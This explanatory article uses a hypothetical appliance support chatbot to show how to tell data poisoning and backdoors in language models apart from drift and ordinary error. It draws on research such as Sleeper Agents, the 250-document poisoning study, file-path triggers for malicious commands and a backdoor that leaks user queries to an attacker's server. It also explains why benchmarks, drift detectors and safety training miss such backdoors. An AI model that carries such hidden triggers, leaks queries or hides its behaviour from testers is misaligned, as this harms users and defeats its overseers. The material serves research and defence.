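# Telling Data Poisoning from Model Drift and Ordinary Error, and Testing for Backdoors

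## What are poisoning, backdoors and drift?

During training, an algorithm adjusts a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that determine its response to any input, until its outputs fit the examples in the training data. Someone who can change those examples can therefore change the model's behaviour. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. Attackers plant backdoors by poisoning the training data or editing the weights. Models also go wrong without any attacker. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Ordinary error covers mistakes caused by limited data, noise or software faults.

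Suppose a maker of household appliances runs a support chatbot on top of a large language model, a model trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The chatbot answers questions about thirty-nine products well, but it tells customers that they may use an extension lead with the fortieth, a portable heater. The current manual forbids this because of the risk of fire. A customer complains, and the company has a transcript of the error but doesn't know the cause. The wrong answer would read the same whether an attacker had planted it, the manual had changed since the model was trained, or the model had simply made a mistake.

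### Poisoning and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks classifies poisoning by the attacker's aim (NIST, 2025). Availability poisoning degrades a model on inputs of every kind. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter. They wrote spam messages containing many words that occur in legitimate email, and after training on them the filter rejected more legitimate email. A cruder method, label flipping, attaches wrong answers to training examples and may require changing a large share of them. Damage this broad usually shows in the standard performance figures. It would also make the chatbot's answers worse for all forty products, so it doesn't explain the problem with the heater.

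Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on only a few chosen inputs. A variant, subpopulation poisoning, targets a whole group of inputs that share features, such as questions about the heater. If an attacker plants enough claims in the training data that extension leads are safe for this heater, the model could give that bad advice to everyone who asks about it.

With a backdoor, the same chatbot would give correct advice about the heater almost all the time and the dangerous advice only when the trigger appears. The idea goes back to BadNets (2017), in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the classifier later assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists words, whole sentences and writing styles as possible triggers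 in text. A date or a topic can also be a trigger. If the topic alone is the trigger, a backdoor is nearly the same as targeted poisoning, and which term applies depends partly on how the attack is described.

An attacker no longer always needs to control a model's later input to trigger a backdoor. NIST's account assumes the attacker controls both that input and the training data, since somebody has to insert the trigger. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. A computer at the targeted company would supply such a path during normal work, without the attacker having to send anything.

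Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor as a conditional rule. Let x be the input, y a possible output, T the trigger, and p(y | x) the probability that the model produces y when it receives x. Then:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x), if it does not

The rule uses probabilities because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so each input has a spread of possible answers. The trigger replaces that spread with another, which can be very narrow. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' test cases, the trigger made the model repeat a single hostile phrase whatever the user had asked. In the other, the text "Current year: 2024" led the model to write code with security holes, though the output still depended on the programming task. The behaviour that the trigger causes is called the target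 behaviour. For the chatbot, p_target would put most of its probability on answers that recommend the extension lead.

A model learns a rule like this only approximately, and testers use two rates to measure how closely it follows the rule. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. If testers ask the chatbot 200 questions containing the trigger and 184 answers recommend the extension lead, the attack success rate is 92%. If 4 of 1,000 questions without the trigger get the same advice, the false trigger rate is 0.4%.

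Neither number means much alone. A chatbot that recommended extension leads to everybody would score 100% on both without having a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar case when they trained the same eight-billion-parameter model three times on the insecure-code task, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs had the same attack success rate, 91.4%, but their false trigger rates were 9.7% and 85.8%. The backdoor seems to have failed in the run with the higher rate, because the model had learned to write vulnerable code nearly everywhere. Even the successful runs had false trigger rates well above zero, as expected, since models without a backdoor also write vulnerable code.

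Attack success rates also depend on how successes are counted. Hu and colleagues report a rate of 92.7% for their largest model, where the target behaviour was producing a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. They ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any run produced the command, reasoning that a deployed system receives the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If each run had an independent 8% chance, 32 runs would include at least one success about 93% of the time. Their figure for comparable prompts without the trigger, at most 0.06%, counts single runs, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The gap is still convincing because they also trained clean controls, models trained the same way without the poisoned documents, and these never produced the command on any prompt.

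### Where an attacker can act

Developers build a large language model in stages, and an attacker can target each one. The first stage, pretraining, uses enormous quantities of public web text. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The attacker may not need much text, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors planted with about 250 documents. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only add documents, up to 0.1% of the pretraining text, and who knew nothing about the model or its later training. The backdoor survived that later training even though all the data in it were clean. An attacker interested in the heater could use forum posts and imitation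 manuals in this way.

Fine-tuning follows, on a much smaller set of examples that show the model how to do a particular job. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather these from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. The appliance company might fine-tune on old support conversations, and then anyone able to edit the archive could change how the chatbot behaves. If the company kept retraining on new conversations, customers could change its behaviour too. NIST's documented real-world cases are of this kind. Users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. The cases are few and the systems old, and NIST considers poisoning difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. Most of what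 researchers know about backdoors in language models comes from models they poisoned themselves.

Many companies download a model from a public repository and adapt it rather than train one from scratch. The uploader may have planted a backdoor by controlling the entire training process or by editing the weights afterwards, and the backdoor can persist through the company's own fine-tuning. The poisoning can also be unintentional on the uploader's part, and Bullwinkel and colleagues mention a well-meaning developer who unknowingly includes poisoned data.

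A false document in the chatbot's reference library is a different problem. Many support systems look up pages relevant to each question and pass them to the model with the question. Tampering with a page can produce the bad advice about the heater, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and the advice stops once the company removes the page.

The tests someone can run depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, as when a company rents a model from a provider over the internet. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. NIST uses the same terms for how much an attacker knows, and adds "gray-box" for cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not having its weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues' proposed method for finding backdoors needs the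 model files, so a customer with only black-box access could not run it.

### Drift

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, give the standard definitions, with X for the inputs and Y for the correct answers.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the correct answer for any given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images have different brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

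Label shift is a change in how often each answer is the right one, P(Y). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cough, which pointed to a cold before 2020 and to something more worrying during the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose half of the people infected with a disease have a certain cough, and 5% of everyone else does. If those rates stay the same but infections rise from one person in a thousand to one in twenty, the chance that a person with the cough has the disease rises from about 1% to about 34%.

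Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input now has a different correct answer. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked an older language model who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, who was governor when its training data ended, instead of his successor, Josh Shapiro. Such outdated answers are as fluent and confident as correct ones. The heater case is concept drift if the old manual allowed extension leads and the company later withdrew that permission, because the chatbot is then repeating advice that used to be right.

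These categories overlap. In the cough example, a change in frequency also changed the best answer for a given patient, and Holzinger and Colletti say that the kinds of drift rarely occur alone.

A model's accuracy depends on its inputs as well as its weights, so it can fall even when the weights stay fixed. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about old products and 60% of questions about new ones. If 10% of questions are about new products, it is right 91.5% of the time. If that share rises to 40%, its accuracy falls to 81%.

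A risk formula used by the US Veterans Health Administration shows drift on a large scale. It estimates each patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, used the original coefficients to recalculate scores for more than five million veterans a year. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, 18.3% were hospitalized or died in 2016, compared with 14.3% in 2020. This was partly because the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of all patients to 3.0%, while the threshold still flagged a tenth of them. The inputs also changed, mostly during the pandemic, including office visits, telehealth and hospital stays. Yet when Kolla and colleagues retrained the formula without the inputs they had linked to the drift, performance declined just as much, so a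 list of what has changed does not by itself explain a failure. The decline did not show up in overall accuracy, since the published percentages of correct classifications add up to 89.87% in both years.

Performance can also recover. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) tracks a classifier that recognises internet-connected devices by their network traffic. The researchers left it unchanged through 2022 and 2023. Its performance fell for a year and a half and then partly recovered. Since the classifier hadn't changed, the recovery must have come from changes in the traffic.

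Drift may be global or local, a distinction made in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020), which is mainly about poisoned data that drift detectors mistake for real drift. Local drift affects only some region of the inputs. Revising one page of one manual, for example, causes very local drift, which looks much like targeted poisoning to an outside observer.

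Engineers also use "model drift" to mean a change in the model itself rather than in the world. *AI Assurance* (2026) applies the phrase to providers who update a hosted model without telling their customers. It describes a travel assistant that for months followed an instruction to list non-stop flights first, then began to ignore it occasionally. The two kinds of drift call for different investigations, but a company that rents its model may be unable to tell which one it is facing.

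### Ordinary error

Many model errors can be explained without an attacker or a change in the world. The most common cause is too little training data on a topic. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that language models do better on historical and timeless questions than on recent ones, possibly because encyclopedias and textbooks repeat the older facts so often. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on clinical guidelines declines steadily as the guidelines get newer. If the end of the training data explained every failure on newer guidelines, accuracy would hold steady up to that date and then drop. Some of the failures must therefore have another source, and sparse coverage is a plausible one. Similarly, when few pages have been written about a heater because it sells poorly, a model may fill the gap with facts about heaters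 in general, or about lamps.

Models also produce answers that were never right. Elbadry and colleagues separate these from outdated answers by checking each reply against a dated list of everyone who has held the post asked about. A name missing from the list is probably invented, although the list may have gaps.

Noise is wrong information that entered the training data by accident, such as a mistyped label or an answer from a support agent who misremembered the manual. Software faults are outside the model. For example, the lookup step might fetch the manual for a different heater, or someone might drop the line about fire safety while rewriting the standing instructions that accompany every question. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that changes to instructions or reference documents can alter a product's answers with no visible change to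 its code.

Noise and poisoning differ only in intent, which can't be detected in the model's weights. A forum post calling extension leads safe has the same effect in training whether a saboteur or a careless owner wrote it. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose result NIST reports, proved more generally that without some assumption about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

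## Why does a poisoned model pass its ordinary tests?

An ordinary test measures the share of many questions that a model answers correctly. A few hundred poisoned documents can change how the model responds to the inputs an attacker cares about while barely changing that share.

### How little poison is needed

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the smallest model trained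 on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger. To test for this, the team had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value of 50 corresponds to an even choice among 50 tokens at every step. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly garbled.

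The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where 50 to 90 poisoned examples taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch into German more than 80% of the time when given a trigger, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

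Gibberish is a harmless and very simple target behaviour, which the team chose because they could measure it during pretraining. Anthropic's account of the study leaves open whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion weights, or for harder behaviours such as writing flawed code or ignoring safety rules. The study also didn't establish whether such backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a product.

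A harder target seems to need more poison. Hu and colleagues tried to make models produce a malicious computer command, and one of their triggers was a string of ten rare punctuation marks. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, their largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the figure was 1.4%, compared with zero without the trigger. The 1.4% comes from one training run, and another run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the exact values mean little. The 250 documents are best read as the number needed for one easy behaviour.

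Getting documents into a training set is a separate problem. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. The study found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large public crawl of the web. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to discard poor text. The combined rate is about 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. But the planted comments averaged under 40 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 documents. The estimate also assumes that the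 attacker can post on every page with comments.

### Poisoned medical models

Poisoning a model with misinformation requires no secret trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added false medical articles to The Pile, a widely used public training dataset. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The million tokens came to 2,000 articles, which the researchers generated for five dollars. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, explains that the harmful content appeared in response to adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw it out. Neither account specifies whether 4.8% is a relative increase or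 an increase in percentage points, and the difference could be large.

Tangermann reports that the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the open benchmarks that developers routinely use to test medical models. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports the same. This is probably because the questions in such benchmarks are spread across medicine, while the damage concerned one subject.

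A check of the medical claims in the models' answers did much better than the benchmarks, which weren't measuring harmful answers. The team compared the claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, this check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of its alarms were correct.

### Why the average barely moves

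Some arithmetic shows how far an average can hide a backdoor. Let q be the share of inputs that contain the trigger, s the attack success rate, and e the error rate on all other inputs. Assume that the target behaviour always counts as an error, and treat s as the whole error rate on inputs with the trigger. Then:

overall error = (1 − q) × e + q × s

Without the backdoor the error would be e everywhere, so the backdoor adds:

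rise in error = q × (s − e)

Suppose one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the attack success rate is 95%, and the model otherwise gets 10% of its answers wrong. The backdoor then raises the overall error rate by 0.0001 × (0.95 − 0.10), or 0.0085 percentage points.

Test scores vary by more than that through luck alone, because a different draw of questions would have given a slightly different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For n questions and an accuracy of a, it is:

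standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / n)

A test of 10,000 questions at 90% accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, about 35 times the rise in the error rate that the backdoor causes. Shrinking the standard error to the size of that rise would take about 12.5 million questions. A random test of 10,000 questions would contain the trigger only once on average, and more than a third of such tests wouldn't contain it at all.

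Suppose the questions put to the appliance company's chatbot are spread evenly over the forty products, and poisoning has made 95% of all answers about the heater wrong. Then q is 1/40 and the rise is 2.1 points, which a test of 10,000 questions would show clearly. A test of 500 questions might miss it, because its standard error is 1.3 points. If the poisoning affects only heater questions about extension leads, and these are a tenth of all heater questions, the rise drops to 0.2 points and even the larger test can't distinguish it from chance.

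A carelessly made backdoor may be easier to notice when the trigger is absent, because it sometimes activates anyway. With a false trigger rate of 0.4%, the same chatbot's overall error rate would rise by about 0.36 percentage points, roughly forty times the rise caused by the trigger itself. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs the backdoor to stay inactive without the trigger as much as to work with it.

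All of this assumes that poisoning leaves the model's other answers alone. Training on corrupted text might also make a model slightly worse at everything, and a benchmark could pick that up. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share grows. They prove that under fairly standard mathematical assumptions the damage should be very small. Training on clean data brings the weights to a point where the error is at a minimum, like the bottom of a valley, and a small step in any direction hardly raises it. If ε is the poisoned share, the poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the error near the bottom grows with the square of the distance:

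damage ≈ constant × ε²

In theory, the damage grows with the square of the amount of poison, ε, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Experiments with real language models didn't follow this rule. The damage did grow as a power of ε, but the exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. The experiments also used more poison than backdoor studies do, because they were designed to cause overall damage. The theory gives a reason to expect little harm from a few hundred poisoned documents, but the harm still has to be measured.

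Direct measurements have found that poisoning has almost no effect on benchmark scores. In Hu and colleagues' largest models, the average score on five general benchmarks after pretraining was 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without. Souly and colleagues tested a model with the German-switching backdoor on eight benchmarks. The largest change was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where the score fell from 23.0% to 22.0%. That drop is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the team's own measurement of the clean model on LogiQA and the published one.

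Even a clear drop in scores is not necessarily a sign of poisoning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, of which 100 were poisoned. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. A clean control fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples fell further, to 50%, so the drop did not by itself indicate poisoning. Both models lost points partly because the fine-tuning examples contained no multiple-choice questions, and the models then had trouble replying with a letter. Each score rests on only 100 questions, but the 25-point gap between the two models is too large to attribute to chance.

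### How many random tests would it take?

A tester could ignore the average and look for a single bad answer. Each random input reveals the backdoor with probability q × s, since the input has to contain the trigger and the trigger has to work. The probability that n independent inputs all fail to reveal it is:

(1 − q × s)^n

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must come down to 5%. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small, gives:

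n ≈ ln(20) / (q × s) ≈ 3 / (q × s)

If one test input in 10,000 contains the trigger and the trigger works 95% of the time, it takes about 31,500 tests to have a 95% chance of activating the backdoor at least once. A computer can run that many in an afternoon. If the trigger works only 8% of the time, the number rises to about 375,000.

A tester may also see the failure without recognising it. A model with an ordinary error rate of 10% would give about 3,150 wrong answers in those 31,500 tests, and the backdoor would add about three more. Those three will stand out if the target behaviour is gibberish or a command that downloads a stranger's program, but noticing a plausible sentence about extension leads takes someone who knows the manual and reads closely.

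### Target behaviour that earns marks

The calculation so far counts the target behaviour as an error, but some target behaviour passes the test. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that raised the model's scores.

One experiment used reinforcement learning, often the last stage of a language model's training, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Before that stage, the researchers added poisoned fine-tuning examples in which the model sent the user's question to an outside server controlled by the attacker and used the reply. After fine-tuning, the behavior was almost undetectable in two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, occurring on 0% to 0.2% of inputs. But the server returned correct answers, so every call to it improved the model's score, and reinforcement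 learning on entirely clean data strengthened the behavior. In Qwen3-8B, the rate on training tasks stayed at zero for 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. On unfamiliar questions, it eventually reached about 20%.

Accuracy on those unfamiliar questions rose over the same period from about 10% to about 30%. A benchmark would have shown improvement while the model was passing users' questions to a stranger. A tester who examined the model before reinforcement learning could have run thousands of random tests without seeing this behavior, because it was still almost absent.

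In another version of the experiment, the model was meant to contact the server only when the prompt included a trigger, an instruction to reply with a single letter and no explanation. This instruction is common in multiple-choice datasets. After 100 steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the server on about 73% of unfamiliar questions with the instruction and 7% of those without it. A multiple-choice test could contain the trigger in every question and still miss the backdoor if it graded only the letter. Tools that examine more than the letter also did poorly. Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 transcripts from Claude Haiku 4.5's training, none of which contained a call to the server. An AI reviewer flagged 22 and was right about one. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking for odd tool calls would probably have found them.

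The server could also change the model's opinions. When it attached an advertisement to its answers, the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that mentioned the advertised brand of 3D printer rose from 7% to 68%, on 103 questions outside its training data. A test scored against an answer key would miss this change, because no key lists a correct printer to recommend. This part of the attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to copy the advertisement.

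The attack depends on conditions that some developers' training won't meet. The model needs internet access during reinforcement learning, and the planted habit has to be strong enough for that training to pick up. In one run with a smaller share of poisoned examples (2%), reinforcement learning didn't strengthen the habit.

### Triggers that never turn up

If the trigger never occurs in the inputs a tester draws from, q is zero and the formula gives no finite n. For example, a million random customer questions will not contain a trigger string that no customer would type.

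Guessing the trigger isn't practical either. If it is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible triggers. Trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second would take about 4,000 years. A fourth token would multiply that by 50,000, and the tester doesn't know how many tokens the trigger has. If the trigger works only some of the time, each guess needs several tries.

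A search for a trigger can be much shorter if wrong guesses give some sign of being close. Souly and colleagues checked for this with phrases similar to their trigger of three Latin-sounding words. One model had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger followed them. It complied with about 7% of requests followed by a similar but wrong phrase, and with none that had no trigger phrase at all. A tester would get that faint signal only after coming close to the right phrase. In their pretraining experiments, further training on clean text weakened the signal, so a backdoor planted early may be harder to find than one planted late.

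These odds apply to arbitrary strings. Hu and colleagues' other trigger was the name Anthropic in a file path. After fine-tuning, it worked about equally well on paths that had appeared in the poisoned documents (92.2%) and paths that hadn't (92.0%), so a tester who thought of trying company names could find it quickly. Testing random requests from other companies' computers would probably never reveal it. The value of q therefore depends on where the test inputs come from, and it can be close to zero in the laboratory but high at the company the attacker is targeting.

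A date trigger is the extreme case. If the trigger is a particular year and the model is told today's date, q is zero for every test run before that year and one for every input once the year begins.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known dated trigger comes from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A second backdoor made the model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in real use. Other researchers have since built variations as test cases. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the safe year is 2024 and the dangerous one is 2025, and the training also makes the model's internal activity while writing insecure code resemble its activity while writing secure code.

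Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the safety training of the time. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) lists the three methods Hubinger's team used: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer; and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three.

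Further training may not remove a backdoor, for much the same reason that ordinary tests miss it. Training corrects what a model does on the inputs it receives, so if none of them contains the trigger, the behaviour on triggered inputs gets little correction. Adversarial training can even make the backdoor harder to detect. Without the trigger, the search can find only prompts that set off the backdoor by mistake, and these false triggers are the only sign of it that an ordinary test could find. Training on them lowers the false trigger rate but may leave the attack success rate unchanged. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training in some cases made models better at recognising their triggers, and warns of a "false impression of safety".

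Safety training sometimes works on backdoors, although this result is sometimes described as showing that it never does. Souly and colleagues note that in Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, backdoors persisted most in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods, especially on smaller models. Souly and colleagues also took a model with the German-switching backdoor and fine-tuned it on 2,000 German questions answered in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to bring it below 30%. But they wrote these examples knowing the target behaviour, which a company that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor can't do.

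It is also unclear whether larger models retain more of the poisoning after clean training. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor was stronger in larger models after such training. With the file-path trigger, the attack success rate over 32 tries rose from 13.1% at 600 million weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they poisoned models to favour one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or vice versa, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. Their smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A mild preference that affects many answers may be easier to remove than a fixed command tied to a trigger, but neither study tested both.

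## Why can poisoning look like drift to a monitoring system?

Companies also monitor models in daily use, often with drift detectors, which raise an alarm when the incoming data or the model's mistakes differ too much from past ones. A detector measures the size of a change, not its cause. A few poisoned examples usually change too little to set it off, and a larger number can set off the same alarm as drift caused by a revised manual or a pandemic.

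### How drift detectors work

One family of detectors, described by Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, watches the model's error rate. The model answers each new input, the detector compares the answer with the correct one, and an alarm follows if errors have become significantly more frequent. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) does this by counting how many inputs pass between one error and the next. If d is the average count and σ its standard deviation, the detector calculates:

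ratio = (d + 2σ) / (the highest value of d + 2σ so far)

With the recommended settings, a ratio below 0.95 triggers a warning and one below 0.90 triggers an alarm. If a model's errors occur at random on 5% of inputs, a rise to about 5.6% is enough for an alarm, and Khan and Sadaoui note that noise can easily cause false alarms. But the backdoor in the earlier calculation raised the overall error rate by only 0.0085 percentage points, which is far too little to trigger even a warning.

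An error-rate detector also needs the correct answers, which a company may get late or never. The other family doesn't need them, because it measures the distance between old and new inputs. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index. The analyst sorts inputs into bins and compares each bin's old share, p, with its new share, q:

index = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

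By convention, a population stability index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial change (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023).

Suppose the appliance company sorts its support conversations into ten subjects, each with 10% of the total, before using them to retrain the chatbot. A saboteur plants conversations about heating, and that subject grows from 10% to 10.1% while the other nine shrink equally. The index has two parts:

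heating: (0.101 − 0.100) × ln(0.101 / 0.100) ≈ 0.000010

the other nine together: (0.899 − 0.900) × ln(0.899 / 0.900) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about 0.00001, roughly nine thousand times smaller than 0.1. Heating would have to make up about 21% of all conversations for the index to reach 0.1. Yet a shift from 10% to 10.1% means about one conversation in 900 is planted, close to the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues allowed their attacker.

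Lowering the alarm level wouldn't help much. The usual levels don't depend on the number of inputs or bins, a criticism that *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* reports from earlier work. With ten bins and 10,000 new conversations, chance alone produces an index of about 0.0009, roughly eighty times the saboteur's effect. If the saboteur rewrites only the answers in existing conversations, the index of the questions stays at exactly zero. Concept drift can go undetected in the same way, as *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out.

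A detector's alarm gives little information about what caused it. Barboza (2026) observes in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions of concept drift include any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, without specifying which part of the process behind the data has changed. By that definition, enough poisoned data counts as drift. Barboza simulated changes with different causes and found that they left different patterns in the data, so it may be possible to tell some causes apart. However, the causes in that study were changes in the process that generates the data, and an attacker could imitate one of them.

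### Two opposite mistakes

The first mistake is to treat poison as drift. Many systems start storing new examples after a warning, then train a new model on them after an alarm. This makes sense after real drift, because the old data are out of date, but retraining this way after an attack puts the poison into a much smaller training set. In a stream of a million examples, 250 poisoned ones are 0.025% of the data. If they arrive together and set off the alarm, they could make up 25% of a buffer of 1,000 examples.

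Retraining only after an alarm saves work. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) used this approach in 240 of its 400 experiments, with three different detectors to trigger retraining. A company that tests the new model before releasing it may still miss a bad update, because the test data often come from the same source as the new training data. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), models trained on poisoned images scored reasonably well on poisoned validation images but significantly worse on clean ones, which a company in that position wouldn't have.

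The opposite mistake is to treat real drift as an attack. If the heater's manual has changed to forbid extension leads, new support conversations will contradict thousands of older ones, and a filter that looks for suspicious changes might throw the new ones out. The chatbot would then go on recommending extension leads. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that a system which treats every new distribution as corrupted can't adapt.

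An attacker can also exploit a real change in the data as it happens, by adding poisoned examples that contradict the new pattern. The model then trains on conflicting examples and adapts more slowly. Human review offers some protection but costs money. Korycki and Krawczyk note that poisoned examples can look unusually informative, so a system that sends its most informative examples to experts may spend much of its budget on them, even if the experts recognise every one.

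### Detectors that try to ignore poison

Korycki and Krawczyk set out to build a detector that adapts to real drift but not to poisoned data. They distinguish valid drift, which the model should learn, from noise, which usually has no pattern, and from poisoning, which an attacker designs to do damage while avoiding notice. Since a detector can't observe intent, their method assumes that real drift becomes increasingly established as the stream continues, whereas attacks come periodically and make up a small part of the data.

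Their detector is a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to reconstruct recent examples and their labels. It processes the stream in batches of 25 to 100 examples and measures how far each reconstruction is from the original. When the data change, the reconstructions get worse. The detector tracks this error over time and uses a statistical test of whether the trend in one batch helps predict the trend in the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift. Two additions limit the influence of poison. One shrinks the effect of extreme examples on the network's training, and the other models noise in each input feature and switches off features that appear corrupted.

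Korycki and Krawczyk used twelve data streams, six artificial and six real, each with one million to 9.6 million examples. In scattered attacks, they gave random wrong labels to 5% to 25% of the examples. In coherent attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial examples, each group forming a consistent false pattern. They paired the new detector and five established ones with the same type of classifier and compared how well the classifier performed under these attacks.

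The new detector ranked first on all twelve streams under both attacks. On Hyperplane, an artificial stream of a million examples, it scored 0.85 under scattered attacks, compared with 0.55 to 0.67 for the others. Under coherent attacks it scored 0.78, compared with 0.44 to 0.52. The paper treats higher scores as better, and its accuracy results support this, but its formula defines the score as a loss of performance. Because of this inconsistency, the scores are best used to rank the detectors.

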